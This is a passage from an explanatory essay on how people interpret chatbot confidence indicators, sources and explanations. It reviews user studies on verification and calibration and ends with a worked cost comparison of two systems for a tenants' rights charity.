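Damani and colleagues report that training of this kind improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas rewards based only on correctness often harm calibration. The method needs training questions with known answers, so its benefits on other kinds of question depend on how well the model applies what it learned to them.

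### What people make of stated confidence

Even when a warning is honest, the reader has to understand it as intended. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

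The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. The wrong advice for the snake plant was to water it every day and keep it in direct sun. Some people saw no indicator, and some saw source icons. Others saw high or low confidence, expressed as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or cautious wording with source icons.

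Showing high rather than low confidence raised people's ratings of the answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. That is a tiny difference, given that the percentages shown were 85% and 30%. Whether the answer was right made the same small difference. The way confidence was shown had no detectable effect on accuracy ratings and only small effects on other ratings. At first, people trusted the chatbot slightly more if they saw a label than a percentage, and had a slightly better impression of it if they saw a label than a speech bubble.

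People may have had good reason to take little notice of the confidence labels. Each saw only one answer and had no record of whether the chatbot was right more often when it expressed "high confidence". The researchers had attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers. Labels might matter more to people who had used a chatbot for months and found its labels accurate.

### Giving the asker something to check

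A passage from a reliable source can help even someone who doesn't know what a chatbot means by "85% confident". Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. By "better", they mean that a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone.

The main example is a maze. A system outputs the answer that there is a way through, and the asker wants to know whether to believe it. If the system draws its route, the asker can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. The route works like the certificates that computer scientists use to check answers. It has the same weakness, because a faulty route does not show that the maze has no way through.

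Many explanations only show the reader something about how a system works. For example, a system that judges whether a restaurant review is favourable may highlight the words that influenced it most, but the reader still has to decide whether the review is favourable.

Fok and Weld's table of earlier studies lists 29 comparisons. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the system together did better than either alone. Of the 24 where it did not, 21 showed no such gain. The other three showed a gain, but people did as well when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

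The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. Several newer experiments test the idea further.

#### A document, a passage or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which about 30% were wrong on average. One wrong answer placed a study of Scottish grouse in Alberta, Canada.

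A third of the people could read the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the rest saw an explanation by a language model. The last two rows of the table are derived from the researchers' published averages.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Judgments that were correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
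| Right answers that people accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers that people caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The differences in overall scores are small enough to be due to chance, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. People who read explanations accepted nearly all the answers, including most of the wrong ones. They also reported more trust in the system that produced the answers than the other groups did, but no more trust in their supporting information.

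This supports Fok and Weld, since a paragraph from the article lets someone check a claim, and an argument for the claim may not. But the comparison put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, while telling participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants who believed this had some reason to defer to the explanations. An explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might have done less harm.

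A passage can confirm that habitat loss threatens an animal without showing that a list of threats is complete. When the answers were lists or summaries, people who had the full article judged correctly more often than those who had explanations. They also did somewhat better than those who had paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

The best display also depends on how often the system is wrong. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, those shown paragraphs would judge only 84% of its answers correctly, because they would reject so many right ones. Those shown explanations would judge 95% correctly, but so would someone who accepted every answer. Paragraphs are worth showing with such a system only if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rechecking a right one.

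#### Marking the doubtful parts

A long answer may contain both solid facts and guesses, so a designer might mark the doubtful parts. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer, and the answers were right half the time. People could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

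One group saw no indication of how uncertain the answer was. Another saw a single bar for the whole answer. A third saw the doubtful words shaded red. The last saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.

The red shading raised the share of questions on which people agreed with the AI from 67% to 73%, with no sign that the increase was confined to right answers. The diagram did not change how often people agreed, but it made them check less. The estimated chance that someone opened a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the chance that they searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

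None of the displays made people more accurate. Every group got between 62% and 66% of the questions right, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have got 50%.

We would expect this from Fok and Weld's argument. The diagram shows the arguments behind the model's claim, but a reader who knows no medicine cannot tell whether they are true, and the percentages come from the same model. But the experiment is not a clean test. The model was often overconfident, so its warnings may have been poor, and the questions were so hard that checking did not always help. One person who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got only half the answers right.

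#### Buttons and warnings

Most chatbots display a small notice saying they can make mistakes. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on whether such notices work. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

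In one study, people used an assistant that was either more or less conversational, and they found the chattier version more credible even when its claims were absurd. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had an optional button for checking the answer against evidence, some had to press such a button before going on, and some had neither. The warning alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

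People who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, so the button may not have caused the fall among them. Because every answer was false, the experiment also could not show whether a button leads people to reject good advice. Still, a designer who wants people to check an answer should offer them more than an icon.

The button also has to lead somewhere useful. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that 947 checked some answers but not all. They most often looked online or read the chatbot's sources, and seldom asked the chatbot how confident it was. In the interviews, one person said they skipped sources when in a rush, and another had followed links to websites that did not exist. Several preferred to see an extract from the source beside the answer. This would save a click and often let readers see at once that a passage did not support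 the claim.

### Finding out later

Feedback helps people stop relying on a bad assistant, so a designer has to find a substitute when feedback is slow or missing. Drivers learn within the hour whether a navigation app sent them the right way. Someone who asks a chatbot how much to save for retirement may take 30 years to find out whether the answer was right, and someone who turns down a job on its advice never learns how that job would have gone.

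In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people rated the chatbot and then learned whether its answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The kind of indicator they had seen no longer made a detectable difference.

It can be reasonable to lose more trust after an error than you gain after a success, as it was for the asker who didn't know whether an unfamiliar source was good or random. But one answer is a poor basis for judging a chatbot that millions of people use, when its maker could give them a much longer record of its accuracy.

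If the outcome becomes known later, the system can record its own answers and compare them with what happened. A weather app could store every forecast and show its users, once a month, how often it rained on the days when it gave a 30% chance. Few people would do this for themselves. For outcomes that are years away, a designer could publish results for shorter-term forecasts on the same subject, such as house prices three months ahead. Users would then have to assume that a system that does well over three months will also do well over ten years, which is far from certain.

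If no outcome ever shows whether the answers were right, someone can still audit them. Suppose a company picks 300 of its chatbot's replies about tax at random, pays accountants to check them, and finds 15 mistakes. The error rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. The sample has to be random because a sample drawn from complaints would miss the errors users don't notice. Approval ratings can't replace the audit, since people may well approve of a chatbot because it agrees with them.

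An auditor can test a system's caution in a similar way. OpenAI's researchers suggest running the same questions at several confidence thresholds and comparing the results. If a model answers only when it is more than 90% sure, fewer than one in ten of its answers should be wrong.

A designer can also give people feedback on their own checking. Airport scanners sometimes add an image of a fake weapon to a picture of a real bag, then show the screener whether they spotted it. A tool that extracts facts from documents could likewise plant an occasional false answer, then reveal and correct it straight afterwards. Someone who missed six of the last ten planted errors would know to read more carefully. This gives quick feedback even when nobody will ever discover the system's real mistakes, but people will overestimate how many of those they catch if the planted errors are much easier to spot.

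### More accurate or easier to check

Imagine a charity has to choose between two systems for answering questions about tenants' rights. System A is right 95% of the time but gives no evidence. System B is right 85% of the time but quotes the regulation it relies on. The charity's volunteers know enough law to check a quotation in three minutes, or to find an answer from scratch in 30. Tenants at home cannot tell whether a regulation applies to them.

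The tenants should use A. They can only accept or ignore what they read, and B would give them three times as many wrong answers. The quotations might even make the wrong answers more convincing.

For the volunteers, the choice depends on how well they check answers and how much harm a wrong one does. The table assumes that they find an answer from scratch whenever they reject one of B's. Two rows use the rates at which people in Irons and colleagues' experiment accepted right answers and caught wrong ones, but keep the checking time at three minutes.

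| How the volunteer works | Minutes per question | Wrong answers left in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of A's answers | 0 | 5 |
| Accepts all of B's answers | 0 | 15 |
| Checks B's answers perfectly | 7.5 | 0 |
| Checks B's answers as well as people with paragraphs did | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| Checks B's answers as well as people with AI explanations did | 5.4 | 8.9 |

With a perfect check, B takes 7.5 minutes per question and prevents the five wrong answers in 100 that A would have left. B is better if a wrong answer takes more than two and a half hours to put right (7.5/0.05 = 150 minutes). Helping a tenant who wrongly moves out could easily take the charity longer than that, while helping one who takes the wrong form to a meeting probably would not.

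Volunteers who check only as well as the people given paragraphs should choose B if a wrong answer sets them back more than about eight hours. If B offered persuasive explanations instead of quotations, and the volunteers checked them as poorly as the people in the experiment did, they would be better off with A however serious the errors, because with B they would spend more time and still let through more wrong answers.

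The charity could help its tenants more by making A cautious. Suppose A sent 13 questions in every 100 to a volunteer instead of answering them, and that it would have got ten of those right and three wrong. The volunteer would spend 30 minutes on each, an average of 3.9 minutes over all 100 questions, and tenants would get two wrong answers instead of five. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer takes more than 130 minutes to put right.
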